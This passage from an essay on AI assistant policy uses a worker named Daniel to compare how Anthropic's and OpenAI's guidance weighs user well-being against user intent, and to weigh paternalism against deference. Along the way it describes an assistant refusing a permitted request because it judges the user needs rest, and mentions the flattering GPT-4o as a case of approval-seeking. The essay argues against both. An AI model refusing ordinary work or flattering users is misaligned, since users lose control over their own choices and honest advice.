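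Suppose Daniel has told an assistant that he misses his children, and now asks it to draft a message accepting extra Saturday shifts. Under either Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy, the assistant should probably write the message and perhaps mention the conflict once. The policies differ more in emphasis, with Anthropic making the user's well-being an explicit part of being helpful and OpenAI putting more weight on faithfulness to what the user intends. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as centered on character and virtue. He also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they do little to guide a model in difficult cases.

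A published policy also describes only what a developer wants. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). If a company asks for considered judgment in its policy but rewards quick approval in training, its models may learn to seek approval, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

### The objection from paternalism

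If the assistant refuses to write Daniel's message because it has concluded that he needs rest, it replaces his judgment with a guess based on a few conversations. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Daniel knows what his rent is, how tired he is and how much the course means to his daughter. The guess would also be hard to correct if the assistant took his protests as further signs of exhaustion. A developer who trains a model to make this mistake affects every user in a similar position, rather than the one family a friend would affect by misjudging Daniel.

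Overriding what people say is just as presumptuous. An assistant that noticed Daniel always accepts extra shifts might ignore his request for help finding a job with shorter hours, because it assumes his behaviour shows what he really wants. This might trap him in a habit he is trying to break.

Deferring to people doesn't fully solve the problem, though, because Daniel's choice and his survey answer conflict, and acting on one means setting the other aside. Some choices also reflect someone else's influence. If a company has designed a product to be hard to put down, respecting a user's choice to keep using it at two in the morning partly means respecting the company's design.

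The better reply to the charge of paternalism is that an assistant can question a choice without taking it away. Suppose the college offers a grant to families below a certain income, and a 38-hour week would bring Daniel's family under the limit. An assistant could tell him so and still write the message if he wanted it. If he then asked for the shorter week, that would show he had refused it earlier because he lacked a fact, which even Bernheim and Rangel would accept as a reason to disregard the refusal. If he kept his 48 hours, his choice would be better evidence that he values what those hours pay for.

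Labour law offers a similar choice of methods. A legal maximum of 38 hours would take away the option that Daniel picked, whereas a right to shorter hours would let him refuse it. The right is usually easier to defend, but people caught in a rat race, like the young lawyers, might vote for a limit, which would then carry out their wishes.

An assistant can also ask Daniel what he wants, but each question takes up his time, so asking makes most sense when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. A reward model can't ask him anything, so the developer has to decide in advance how often a good response should question what the user asked for. If raters favour a warning every time, Daniel will have to defend a decision he made months ago, but if they always favour the response that does what the user asked, he may never hear about the grant.
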